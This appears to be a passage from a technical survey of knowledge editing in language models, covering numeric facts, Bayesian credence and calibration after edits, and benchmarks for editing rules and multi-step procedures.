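| Editor | Edited prompt: new wins | Gap | Paraphrases: new wins | Gap | Loss on similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 44.6 | -1.4 | 44.4 | -1.3 | 0.0 |
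| Fine-tuning | 99.6 | 45.9 | 99.5 | 45.7 | 5.6 |
| MEND | 99.4 | 64.5 | 96.5 | 28.8 | 1.0 |
| ROME | 99.7 | 95.5 | 98.0 | 59.5 | 0.6 |
| MEMIT | 99.5 | 87.4 | 94.4 | 42.1 | 0.3 |
| Fact in the prompt | 98.9 | 58.6 | 93.3 | 30.8 | 0.3 |

ROME can clearly insert objects of this mixed kind, but the scores combine numbers with names, so they don't show whether numbers are harder. The "new wins" score is also weak for numbers. Japan's old and new populations both begin with "125.", and if the tokens divide there, the shared part cancels:

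$$\frac{P(\text{125.44M})}{P(\text{125.96M})}=\frac{P(\text{44M}\mid\text{125.})}{P(\text{96M}\mid\text{125.})}$$

A model that now gives Japan's population as 12 million would still pass if it ranked "44M" above "96M" after "125.", even though it would be unlikely to write "125." in the first place. The gap between the two figures' probabilities is more informative, because it can be large only if the model gives the exact new figure a high probability.

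Quantities needed a new test of specificity because CounterFact checks other subjects with the same object, and hardly any other city has exactly Seattle's 733,920 residents. Ammar Khodja and colleagues instead chose similar subjects with their own values, such as China for an edit to Japan, and measured how much probability the correct value lost. That loss can't exceed the value's original probability. If GPT-J gave China's exact population a probability of 1%, the loss could be at most one percentage point, even if the edited model's answer was off by a billion.

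Research since 2025 has added numeric facts without testing them separately. Duan and colleagues include heights in meters, weights in kilograms and lengths in kilometers among the relations in their same-subject benchmark. Chen and colleagues kept quantities, times and coordinates in UniEdit, but they report results by field and type of question, not by type of value. Their top-five scoring rule is especially lenient for numbers. For example, one edit gives 2010 as the year a version of Firefox first appeared. Llama 3.1 splits 2010 into "201" and "0", and only ten digits can complete the year, so five digits picked at random would include the right one about half the time.

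### One revised population figure

Suppose a statistics office finds that it counted some residents of Aldport, an invented city, twice, and lowers its population figure for the city from 500,000 to 480,000. Aldport covers 200 square kilometers, had 400,000 residents at the previous census and has a total annual income of $12 billion. The nearby city of Norwick has 490,000 residents, and only the capital is larger than either.

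| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Aldport's population | 500,000 | 480,000 |
| Residents per square kilometer | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| Growth since the previous census | 25% | 20% |
| Income per person | $24,000 | $25,000 |
| Aldport's rank by population | 2nd | 3rd |
| Norwick's rank by population | 3rd | 2nd |
| "About half a million people live in Aldport" | True | True |
| Aldport's area | 200 km² | 200 km² |

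The triple covers only the first row. Population and density both fall by 4%, while income per person rises. Aldport's rank changes only when a revision moves it past another city. Here that city is Norwick, whose rank also changes even though the edit doesn't mention it. All of this assumes that the edit is a correction, not an update.

A model could calculate the new density by dividing the population by the area, but it may also have memorized "2,500 people per square kilometer" from an encyclopedia. In that case, even a perfect edit to the population leaves the old density unchanged. Because ROME's key does not depend on the relation, the edited model might also output 480,000 people per square kilometer as Aldport's density.

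*Propagation and Pitfalls* (2024) comes closest to testing such consequences. Its benchmark, ReCoE, checks edits through questions that require comparing, ranking, sorting, counting, adding up or subtracting. For each sorting question, the language model Claude identified the property involved, such as city population, and listed ten similar entities. These questions could detect the change in Norwick's rank. Density and percentage growth require division, which isn't among the question types.

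An edit can also start from a derived figure. If a user corrects Aldport's density to 2,400, either the population or the area must be wrong. *Complexity and Approximation of Fixing Numerical Attributes in Databases Under Integrity Constraints*, a database paper from 2005, addresses this kind of problem by making the smallest total change that repairs the inconsistent numbers, and notes that squared and absolute differences can lead to different repairs. For Aldport, the choice is between removing 20,000 people and adding about 8.3 square kilometers. The area change is a much smaller number but a slightly larger percentage, 4.2% against 4%.

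## Degrees of confidence (from mid-2024)

Aldport's figures would be easier to fix if each came with a measure of its reliability. Someone who trusted the land survey more than the census would lower the population and leave the area alone. But a triple has no place for such a measure. The triple (Aldport, population, 480,000) is the same whether the figure comes from a full recount or an anonymous web page, and an editor inserts it the same way.

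Philosophers call the degree of confidence in a statement a credence and write it as a number from 0 to 1. Credence is different from typicality, since a person can be certain of a claim about what is typical, such as that most birds fly. In 2024 researchers compared an edited model with an ideal reasoner that follows the rules for revising credences. Later studies measured how editing affects a model's confidence.

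### Weighing evidence and forcing an answer

Suppose a reader has a credence of 0.9 that a bridge opened in 1932, then finds an article that denies it. The odds in favor of 1932 were 9 to 1. If such an article is four times as likely to appear when the date is wrong as when it is right, the evidence favors the denial 4 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

$$\frac{9}{1}\times\frac{1}{4}=\frac{9}{4},\qquad \text{credence}=\frac{9}{9+4}\approx0.69$$

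The reader should still think the bridge opened in 1932, but with less confidence. A second article of the same strength would lower the credence to 0.36 if it came from an independent source, while a copy of the first article would leave it at 0.69.

ROME's objective has no term for the strength of the evidence, so it pushes the new object's probability toward 1 whether the fact is doubtful or certain. A high probability doesn't make an edit durable, though. Wen and Zhang (2025) found in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that later fine-tuning erased edited facts more readily than facts from the original training.

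With in-context editing, the model's earlier confidence still affects the answer. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*, asked Llama 2 for the official language of Marcellin Champagnat's country, which is France. Before the edit, the model rated "French" about 1,160 times as likely as "English". A prompt stating that the official language of France is English cut this ratio to about 1.7, so "French" remained the more likely answer. Bi and colleagues attribute such failures to "stubborn knowledge", meaning facts that the model holds too confidently or for which the edit does too little to raise the new answer's probability. Earlier confidence can't be the whole explanation, because the edits succeeded in two of their four published examples where the initial ratio against the new answer was even higher.

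Their remedy, DeCK, compares the model's probabilities with and without the edit in the prompt. It first boosts words related to the edit and excludes unlikely ones, then scores each remaining word $x$ by

$$\log P_{\text{edit}}(x)-\gamma\log P_{\text{original}}(x)$$

On MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-step questions about edited facts, DeCK raised the accuracy of IKE on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 31.6% to 54.7%. But when $\gamma$ is 1, the subtraction cancels the earlier confidence. In the bridge example, dividing the new odds of 9 to 4 by the old odds of 9 to 1 gives odds of 1 to 4, so the rule would choose the denial even though the credence in 1932 should still be 0.69. Bi and colleagues treat every edit as true, so ignoring the old answer makes sense in their setting, but it would be a mistake for a doubtful article.

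### What an edited model should conclude

The classical theory of belief revision, known as AGM after its three founders, treats each statement as either believed or not, much as a triple is either in a database or absent. Bayesian theories allow degrees of belief. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, use the Bayesian approach as their standard and list twelve open problems with editing, several of which concern what a model should conclude from an edit.

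The right conclusion to draw from evidence can depend on background beliefs. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple counts as evidence for it. If every raven seen so far was black and the apple was the last unexamined object in the world, the apple proves the claim. If billions of objects remain unexamined, it adds almost no support. Two people with different estimates of how many remain can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same apple. To judge whether a model's response to an edit is reasonable, a researcher would therefore need to know the model's background beliefs, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked them.

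An edit can also leave several possibilities open. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. *EVEDIT*'s anchors address this difficulty by fixing which facts stay true, whereas a Bayesian needs a probability for each possibility. An editor should be able to change even a model's most basic beliefs, but some edits have consequences that no one can list. For example, there is no set of correct answers for testing a model edited to believe that the moon is made of cheese.

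Edit requests such as "The Space Needle is in London" also don't identify their source. A model should accept a correction from its developers but may have good reason to doubt the same claim from an anonymous user. In the bridge example, the source's reliability determines whether the evidence counts 4 to 1 or hardly at all.

Even when a credence should clearly change, the size of the change is hard to label. Hase's 2021 benchmark treated whether vipers are venomous as independent of whether they are vertebrates. But for a newly discovered species, learning that it is a vertebrate should change the credence that it is venomous, and experts might disagree about how much. Averaging their estimates may not help, because if half of them give 0.1 and half give 0.9, the average of 0.5 represents no one's view.

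### A Bayesian agent as the standard

To avoid the labeling problem, Hase and colleagues built an invented world in which they could calculate the right credences. They took 100,000 Wikidata facts covering 10 relations and linked the relations in five pairs. For example, where someone studied affects their likely occupation, and their birthplace affects their likely citizenship.

They then generated a training text of 204 million tokens. It has ten sentences for each subject and relation. At least six of these name the main object, and the rest may name other objects. The text also includes statements labeled as true or false, some of them combined with "and", "or" and "not".

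Their standard is a Bayesian agent that counts these sentences. If $n_o$ is the number of times the text gives object $o$ for a subject and relation, the agent's credence is

$$p(o\mid s,r)=\frac{1+n_o}{\sum_{o'}(1+n_{o'})}$$

Adding 1 to each count keeps an object the agent hasn't yet seen from having a credence of zero. In a simplified case with two schools, suppose eight sentences say that Arthur Green studied at Yale and two say that he studied at a school of architecture. The credences are then 9/12 (0.75) for Yale and 3/12 (0.25) for the school of architecture.

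The agent treats an edit as extra sightings of the new object. In the reported experiments, it adds the smallest number that brings the credence to at least 0.95. Here that is 168, since (3 + 168)/(12 + 168) = 0.95. To work out a dependent fact $o_d$, such as Green's occupation, it averages over the possible schools $o_u$:

$$p(o_d\mid s,r_d)=\sum_{o_u}p(o_d\mid r_d,r_u,o_u)\,p(o_u\mid s,r_u)$$

If 70% of the architecture school's graduates become architects and 10% of Yale's do, the credence that Green is an architect rises from 0.25 to 0.67. The agent should conclude that he is probably an architect.

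Hase and colleagues trained a model with 83 million parameters on this text, and it learned more than 90% of the facts. They edited it with a form of LoRA that makes a rank-one change to MLP weights, much as ROME does. The table covers edits that should change the answer to a dependent question. "Agreement" is how often the model's answer matched the agent's, and "error" is the average difference between their probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1.

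| Statement tested | Agreement before | Agreement after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited statement | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Dependent statement, same subject | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Same relation, another subject | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependent relation, another subject | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Every edit succeeded on the statement it targeted, but almost none changed the dependent answer. After one edit gave Grace Stone Coates a new university, the agent's best guess about her occupation changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's did not. Across all edits, including those that required no dependent change, agreement on dependent statements fell from 93% to 76%.

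The low error on the edited statement doesn't show that the model learned graded confidence, because an editor that always pushed the probability to 1 would miss a target of 0.95 by only 0.05. The experiments would need targets like 0.6 to test whether an edit can produce moderate confidence.

The 1% figure also partly reflects the standard used. The training text states occupations directly, but the agent infers them from the school alone. That is correct in the invented world, where the school determines the odds for every occupation sentence. In the real world, someone who had often read that Coates was a producer would have little reason to change their mind after learning that she attended a different university. Subjects whose occupation never appears in the training text would make a fairer test. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian agents are possible and that a larger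 model might do better.

They also checked whether the model's probabilities were consistent with each other. The probability of completing a sentence with an object should equal the probability of labeling the finished sentence true. The two differed by 0.40 on average before the edits and 0.52 after. The errors for "and", "or" and "not" hardly changed, because the model had never learned what those words mean. Edits went better when they corrected facts the model had failed to learn. All of these edits worked, and 97% of the dependent answers still agreed with the agent's.

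### Probabilities and stated confidence

A model can express confidence through the probability of its answer or through the words it uses. Hase and colleagues give the example of a model that is 80% confident that Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter*. It could give that title a probability of 80%, or it could always answer "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". If $y$ is the title and $c$ the comment after it, the probability of the whole answer is

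$$p(y,c)=p(y)\,p(c\mid y)$$

If an editor wants to raise the confidence to 95%, setting $p(y)$, the probability of the title, to 0.95 doesn't control $p(c\mid y)$, so the model could still add that it is 80% sure or only guessing. Training the model always to give the title and say that it is 95% sure requires $p(y)$ to rise to 1, and a program that reads only that probability will treat the model as certain.

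No one knows which of these measures better reflects what a model has learned, so an editor can't simply choose one. Many chat models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to give answers that people prefer. This can teach them to put uncertainty into words or to avoid expressing it, and can make their probabilities less reliable. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that a single direction in a model's hidden states governs how uncertain its wording is. The uncertainty in the wording correlated only moderately with semantic uncertainty, which is roughly how much the meaning of the model's answers varies when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

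*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) inserts "possibly", "certainly" or "I'm 75% confident that" into sentences built from triples, then measures the effect on the model's accuracy and on how closely its probabilities match that accuracy. Running such sentences before and after an edit would show whether the new fact had acquired a stated confidence as well as a higher probability.

### Calibration on edited facts

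A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with a probability of 80% are right. In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) measured calibration for ROME, MEND and IKE on five models and their RLHF versions. Their edits introduced false facts, such as that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. They counted the true answer as correct before an edit and the new, false answer as correct after it.

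One of their scores groups $N$ answers into bins by probability, with $n_b$ answers in bin $b$:

$$\mathrm{MCS}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\big(\mathrm{conf}(b)-\mathrm{acc}(b)\big)$$

Positive and negative differences can cancel, so the total is average confidence minus overall accuracy. A negative score means the model is underconfident. The table gives results for reworded prompts, in percent. Average confidence was calculated by adding the score to the accuracy.

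| Model | Accuracy before | Confidence before | Accuracy after ROME | Confidence after ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 18.4 | 15.2 | 52.9 | 42.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 21.6 | 32.0 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.0 | 12.7 | 69.0 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.5 | 9.4 | 67.3 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | 7.6 | 67.1 | 52.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.8 | 16.3 | 37.9 | 35.8 |

Confidence rose in every model, but accuracy rose more. The score fell in all ten models with ROME and in nine with IKE, while MEND had no consistent effect. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds as soon as the new answer is clearly more probable than the others, so its probability need not match its accuracy. RLHF usually made models more confident. In some of them, such as the chat version of Llama 2, this partly offset the effect of editing. Underconfidence causes practical problems. For example,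 a help service that passes low-probability answers to a human operator would pass on many correct ones.

Some of the shift follows from the arithmetic. A model with 0% accuracy can't be underconfident, and one with 100% accuracy can't be overconfident, so an edit that raises accuracy pushes the score toward underconfidence. Qwen2.5 began at 0%, so its score was almost bound to fall. IKE produced the same shift without changing any weights, which also suggests that weight changes aren't the main cause.

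A model can count as underconfident here and still give the edited answer with high confidence. Llama 3, edited with ROME, had an average confidence of 94% on the exact prompt used for the edit. These scores also don't measure how well a model weighs evidence, because a model that confidently says DiCaprio is Syrian counts as well calibrated.

### Judging documents after a thousand edits

Deployed models often receive documents from a search system and have to choose between a document and what they remember. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested whether 1,000 edits affect this choice for facts that no one edited. For a question $q$ and a passage $c$, the score compares an alternative answer with the one the model originally remembered:

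$$M=\log P(y_{\text{alternative}}\mid q,c)-\log P(y_{\text{remembered}}\mid q,c)$$

Some passages agree with the remembered answer, and some report a real update. Others make a false claim, either plainly or with an unsupported appeal to authority. A good model should accept the updates and reject the false claims.

Anand then ranked the model's decisions by how strongly it favored one answer. A system that answers only when the preference is strong should make few errors. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages the error rate over every possible cutoff, so a higher value is worse. These results are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 174 facts it reliably recalled before editing. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

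| Change to the model | MMLU | Spread of scores, relative to before | Increase in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Random noise of matched size | 62.50% | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Cautious LoRA | 62.75% | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 0.53 | 0.164 |

LoRA left the model's MMLU score unchanged and MEMIT lowered it slightly, but both made the model much worse at judging passages. LoRA made it more likely to keep its remembered answer, while MEMIT made it more likely to follow the passage. Its accuracy when answering from a correct, an outdated and a misleading document together fell from 59.2% to 47.1% with LoRA and to 45.4% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's result is less informative because the edited model's MMLU score was close to chance.

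The evidence that MMLU held steady is weaker than it looks. Every score in the paper is a multiple of 0.25 points, which suggests a test of 400 questions, too few to rule out a loss of several points. LoRA also tripled the model's perplexity, from 9.8 to 29.0, and random noise that raised perplexity almost as much increased AURC by 0.088, compared with 0.107 for LoRA. MEMIT provides better evidence because it raised perplexity only to 11.5. On a second model, Mistral, the size of LoRA's effect is uncertain, because the increase in AURC ranged from 0.047 to 0.149 depending on the order of the same edits.

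These results are compatible with those of Hasegawa and colleagues, who tested edited facts and compared average confidence with accuracy. Anand tested unedited facts and measured whether the model's strongest preferences were its most reliable ones. Either measure can change without the other. Suppose a model gives four answers with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, and two are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, whichever two are right. But a system that gives only the two most probable answers makes no errors if those are the right ones, and gets both wrong if they aren't. Halving all four probabilities would make the model underconfident without changing their order.

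Anand also reports the expected calibration error, which averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. It rose from 0.296 to 0.299 with LoRA and to 0.311 with MEMIT, so this common measure barely reflected the decline.

### Whether models have beliefs to revise

Assigning credences to a model assumes that it has beliefs. Hase and colleagues discuss an objection from Jacob Andreas, who argued in 2022 that a model trained on many people's writing represents the beliefs of whichever author it is imitating and has none of its own. An edit doesn't specify an author, so it would be unclear whose beliefs it changes. This might explain why some edits fail when the context changes. On another view, the model is like a database, which can store contradictory entries because it has no aim of being truthful.

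The main reply is that RLHF rewards truthful and consistent answers over the views of individual authors, and some philosophers consider this enough for a model to have beliefs. Hase and colleagues accept that no one knows how much RLHF does this. When an edit fails to spread, the cause could therefore be the editor, the model's general inconsistency, or its imitation of the training text. The objection applies especially strongly to their own small model, which had no RLHF.

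Even if a model has beliefs, it might have no way to revise them that an editor could use. It is trained to predict a fixed body of text, which is a different task from updating beliefs when new information arrives. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues found in 2024 that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved reliable, which suggests some ability to weigh evidence. Reliable probabilities also matter in practice if models have no beliefs, because a help service needs them to decide which answers are uncertain enough to pass to an operator.

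On the database view, keeping the facts consistent is the developers' job. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) takes a similar approach by storing claims outside the weights, each with a source and a confidence level. If several programs rate a claim, the system uses the lowest rating. The source and rating determine whether the system asserts the claim, hedges or declines to answer. The system doesn't accept every correction from a user, since that would be flattery. If a new claim contradicts a stored one, the system keeps the one with the higher confidence. Bayes' rule would also lower the confidence in the claim that is kept, as in the bridge example.

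## Rules and procedures (from 2025)

The edits described so far change claims that are either true or false, such as Aldport's population. People also ask models how to work something out or carry out a task. Recalling that Aldport has 480,000 residents only requires a stored answer. Applying a rule requires working out the answer for a new case, such as dividing population by area to find the density of an unfamiliar city. Carrying out a procedure requires taking several steps in a workable order, as when a statistics office runs a census. A model can recite the density formula but divide wrongly, or divide correctly but plan a census that counts people twice.

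### A software upgrade as a list of triples

Suppose an online shop upgrades its software in five steps:

1. Download the new version.
2. Back up the database.
3. Install the new version.
4. Test the shop.
5. If the tests fail, restore the backup.

Triples could record these as (shop upgrade, has step, back up the database) and so on. Such a list loses several things.

| Lost | In the upgrade | Possible mistake |
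|---|---|---|
| Order | The backup comes before the installation | Staff back up a database that the new version has already damaged |
| Precondition | Restoring requires a backup | Staff try to restore a backup that no one made |
| Branch | Staff restore the backup only if the tests fail | Staff undo a successful upgrade |
| Goal | Run the new version without losing orders | Staff skip the backup to save time |

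MEMIT couldn't insert this list in one batch anyway, because the five triples share a subject and relation but have different objects.

Extra triples such as (download, followed by, backup) can recover the sequence of steps, but they make the procedure harder to change. Suppose a manager notices that customers keep placing orders after the backup, and that restoring the backup would erase those orders. The shop should therefore close before the backup. An editor would have to replace the object of (download, followed by, backup) with "close the shop", then add (close the shop, followed by, backup). If only the first edit worked, the model would have no next step after closing the shop. The editor would also have to add a step that reopens the shop at the end, whether or not the tests pass.

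The same change is simple to make in text. *Tailoring with Targeted Precision* (2023) describes language-model agents that adapt written procedures to a user's needs by outputting operations on numbered steps. For the shop, insert(1, "Close the shop") and insert(5, "Reopen the shop") would add these steps after steps 1 and 5. A replace operation rewrites a step, or deletes it if the new text is empty. One agent suggests changes that meet the user's request, and another suggests changes that keep the procedure workable, such as reopening the shop.

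### Edited facts inside a script

*SCEDIT* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an edited fact carries over to instructions that depend on it. For example, Singapore now lets Chinese tourists enter without a visa, but instructions from a model with outdated information may still include applying for one. Each list of instructions, called a script, has at most nine short steps.

It has 1,830 false edits from CounterFact and 1,762 real changes from WikiFactDiff, with about four "how" questions for each. GPT-4o wrote the questions and, for each question, a script that uses the old fact. For the token-level test, Li and colleagues cut the script off just before the old object and checked whether the edited model assigned the new object a higher probability than the old one. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, one prompt asks how a Chinese traveler can visit it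 and ends at "Step 4: Buy a flight ticket to". Similar prompts about other subjects, such as the Louvre, test specificity.

For the text-level test, the model wrote whole scripts, and GPT-4o rated them from 1 to 7 on whether the steps are logically possible, whether they fit the edit, whether the script mixes old and new facts, and whether it is complete. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the CounterFact edits. The first three columns are percentages and the last two are ratings.

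| Editor | Edited prompt | Script prompts | Scripts about other subjects | Fits the edit | Steps possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.3 | 9.2 | 92.5 | 2.48 | 6.74 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 98.8 | 8.4 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 90.2 | 75.7 | 4.32 | 6.41 |
| MEMIT | 98.6 | 58.9 | 92.1 | 3.67 | 6.54 |
| Fact in the prompt | 92.3 | 77.0 | 56.5 | 4.35 | 6.36 |

Across the editors and models, scores on script prompts averaged 27% lower than paraphrase scores from the standard CounterFact test. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 74.8% on script prompts, compared with the 96.4% that Meng and colleagues reported for paraphrases, and MEND fell from 65.4% to 32.9%. The comparison is approximate because ScEdit uses only some of the CounterFact records.

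The token-level test stops too early to check the rest of the script. In the Eiffel Tower example, it ends at the plane ticket, just before the step of applying for a Schengen visa. A traveler would also need that visa for Rome, but an edit that moved the tower to Tokyo would make the step wrong, and the test would not detect the error.

Whole scripts reveal other failures. After ROME edited a model to treat English as the native language of the mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes, the model passed the token-level tests but wrote a script about Arabic. Fine-tuning produced a script that kept repeating "English". Across all results, the correlation between the script-prompt score and the rating for how well the script fit the edit was only 0.17.

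That rating also has problems. A script that names only the old object scores 1, one that names both scores 2, and one that names neither scores 3. The unedited model averaged 2.48, so if nearly all of its scripts scored 1 or 3, about three-quarters of them named neither object. A script can also depend on a fact without mentioning it. Human raters agreed only weakly on whether scripts fit the edit, and no better than chance on whether scripts mixed old and new facts.

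ScEdit tests facts used within procedures. Every edit still replaces the object of a triple, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. No edit changes the procedure itself by adding a step, reordering steps or altering a condition.

### From a rule to its cases

Some researchers use rules to handle the consequences of editing a fact. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) takes logical rules from knowledge bases and uses them to update related facts. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2025) uses such rules to write test questions. In both, the rules stay fixed while a fact changes.

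In *RuleEdit*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2025) edited rules and tested whether the model then answered correctly about individual cases. Their main set has 9,450 rules and 90,675 cases from law, medicine and history. A legal rule might set the penalty for drivers whose breath alcohol is between 0.20% and 0.80%, and a case asks about a driver at 0.56%. A medical rule gives the effect of anticoagulants, and a case asks about warfarin. The historical "rules" are closer to dated facts. One gives a soccer player's club from 1976 to 1981, and the case asks about 1979 to 1980.

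They applied the edits to Llama 2 one after another. The scores are F1, in percent.

| Editor | Rule, after 3 edits | Cases, after 3 edits | Rule, after all edits | Cases, after all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 85.9 | 95.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| MEND | 29.2 | 24.4 | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| GRACE | 93.3 | 3.9 | 85.8 | 1.9 |
| LoRA | 50.9 | 8.1 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| RTE | 83.0 | 68.7 | 38.8 | 39.3 |

ROME applied rules to their cases after three edits, though that is a tiny sample, and later lost the rules and the cases together. Its final scores therefore don't show that it can't apply a rule to its cases. GRACE kept the rules but almost never applied them. RTE, the paper's own method, doesn't change the model's weights. It compresses each rule into stored vectors and, for each question, adds a combination of the relevant ones to the model's attention layers. RTE's training included cases as well as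 rules, so it was trained to connect them.

Many of these cases need little reasoning. In the published examples, the answer to the case repeats the answer to the rule word for word, so the model only has to recognize that the rule applies. Even that can require information the rule doesn't give. For example, one rule covers property "with significant value", and its case depends on $10,000 counting as significant.

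### Formula, description and worked instance

In 2026, Zhang, Hou and colleagues introduced a different benchmark, also called RuleEdit, with 80 geometry rules. Each rule appears as a formula, a description in words and a worked instance. Wang, Zhao and colleagues expanded it to 200 rules from mathematics and physics, called RuleEdit-200, in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). One edit changes the formula for the geometric mean from $\sqrt{ab}$ to $\sqrt{a+b}$.

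| Form | Prompt | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | The geometric mean of $a$ and $b$ | $\sqrt{a+b}$ |
| Description | The geometric mean in words | The square root of the sum |
| Instance | The geometric mean of 16 and 9 | $\sqrt{16+9}=5$ |

Under the original rule, the last answer would be 12. For rules, the benchmark measures rule understanding, which is whether the edit holds consistently across all three forms, and instance portability, which is whether the model applies the new rule to other numbers.

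Wang and colleagues ran causal tracing separately on each form, adding noise to the rule's name and restoring MLP states. The strongest effects were at the last token of the name, but in different layers for different forms.

| Model | Formula and description | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 to 4 | 13 to 15 |
| Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, 7B | 3 to 5 | 12 to 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7 to 9 | 15 to 16 |

The tracing set had 1,000 examples of each form, but these were 200 examples copied five times, so the evidence is weaker than the total suggests. It is also unclear whether the middle layers perform the calculation. Before the edit, GPT-J answered a question about the geometric mean of 12 and 13 by multiplying them but not taking the square root.

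Distributed Multi-Layer Editing (DMLE) applies MEMIT's least-squares update twice, once to the early layers for the formula and description together, and once to the middle layers for the instance. The formula and description prompts for the geometric mean begin with the same words, so they should have nearly the same key. Later layers would then have to use the rest of the prompt to select the right form, as they seem to do with dates.

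The table averages the results over the four models, in percent.

| Editor | Edited prompt | Instance portability | Rule understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 83.1 | 31.2 | 14.9 |
| MEMIT | 84.3 | 31.5 | 15.9 |
| GRACE | 93.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Rule in the prompt | 87.0 | 43.2 | 25.8 |
| DMLE | 86.0 | 57.1 | 76.0 |

DMLE beat prompting, the next-best method, by 13.9 points on portability and 50.2 on rule understanding. But the other methods received only one form of the rule at a time, while DMLE received all three. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of DMLE that inserts all three forms in the same fixed layers, without using the tracing results. On Qwen2, it scored 82.5% for rule understanding, compared with 19.6% for MEMIT and 87.6% for DMLE, so most of the gain came from supplying the missing forms.

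Choosing layers by tracing had a larger effect on portability, raising it from 50.6% with fixed layers to 64.6% with DMLE. On Llama 3, portability rose only from 35.5% to 41.2%, and DMLE succeeded on just 54% of the edited prompts. A fairer comparison would also put all three forms in the prompt.

The answer to one portability question, the geometric mean of 12 and 13, is 5 under the new rule. This is the same number as in the edit, so a model that had memorized it would get the question right. GPT-J wrote out $\sqrt{12+13}$, which is better evidence that it applied the rule. It also solved the edited law of refraction for an unknown angle. But when asked for the arithmetic mean, it began to define the geometric mean instead.

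Wang and colleagues left out long rules and heavily conditional ones, so RuleEdit-200 covers one-line formulas but few branches like the one in the shop's upgrade.

### Editing a step, an inference or a skill

Some recent work changes other model abilities. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) updates the code that models write when a software library retires a function. Its benchmark covers more than 70 retired functions from eight Python libraries and includes only cases where the model initially used the retired function. AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, was the most effective of ten methods but did poorly on specificity. Such an edit replaces one call in a program and usually leaves the surrounding steps unchanged.

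*Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) edits a model's patterns of inference in propositional logic, such as concluding "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B". In experiments on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, editing one pattern disturbed another in proportion to how much their circuits, the sets of model components that produce each behavior, overlapped. The paper's method, REdit, first trains the model to separate the circuits and then makes the edit. It beat standard editors at three levels of difficulty.

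Two papers from late 2026 try to change a model's skill directly by having a stronger model edit its weights. In *Keel* (2026), the stronger model receives a task description and rewrites the weights of a vision-language model. In each of three sessions, which lasted 7.6 to 11.8 hours, the editor wrote its own analysis code and ran the smaller model up to 40 times. *Temporal Weight Surgery* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra to repair a model's ability to locate events in videos. The editor can inspect hidden states and calculate new weights from them, but it can't use gradients. Neither method needs a triple, but locating an event in a video is not a procedure whose steps an examiner could check one by one.

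Developers can also keep procedures outside the weights. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes written "skills" for programming agents. A skill contains numbered steps, preconditions, forbidden actions and known ways to fail, with the most important constraints near the beginning. Developers could then add a step to the shop's upgrade just by editing a document.

### A fair test of an edited procedure

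A benchmark for editing procedures would need to change the procedure itself and then test more than whether the model can recite it. In the shop example, the edit would add a step to close the shop before the backup and another to reopen it at the end.

| Question after the edit | Correct answer | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| What should happen just before the backup? | Close the shop | New step |
| The shop is already closed and the download is done. What next? | Back up the database | Precondition |
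| The tests failed. What next? | Restore the backup, then reopen | Branch |
| The tests passed. What next? | Reopen the shop | Branch |
| Does a test copy with no customers need to close? | No | Goal |
| How do staff refund an order? | Same as before | Specificity |

The scoring should allow more than one order, since staff can download the new version before or after closing the shop. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-Generated Procedural Knowledge for Virtual Laboratory Planning* (2026) repairs laboratory procedures by reordering their steps, with a penalty for each broken rule, such as "open a bottle before drawing liquid". A benchmark could count broken rules in the same way and check separately for missing steps, which reordering can't add.

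The model should also carry out the upgrade in a simulated shop where customers keep placing orders during the process. It would pass if the shop reopened with every order intact, running the new version if the tests succeeded and the old one if they failed.

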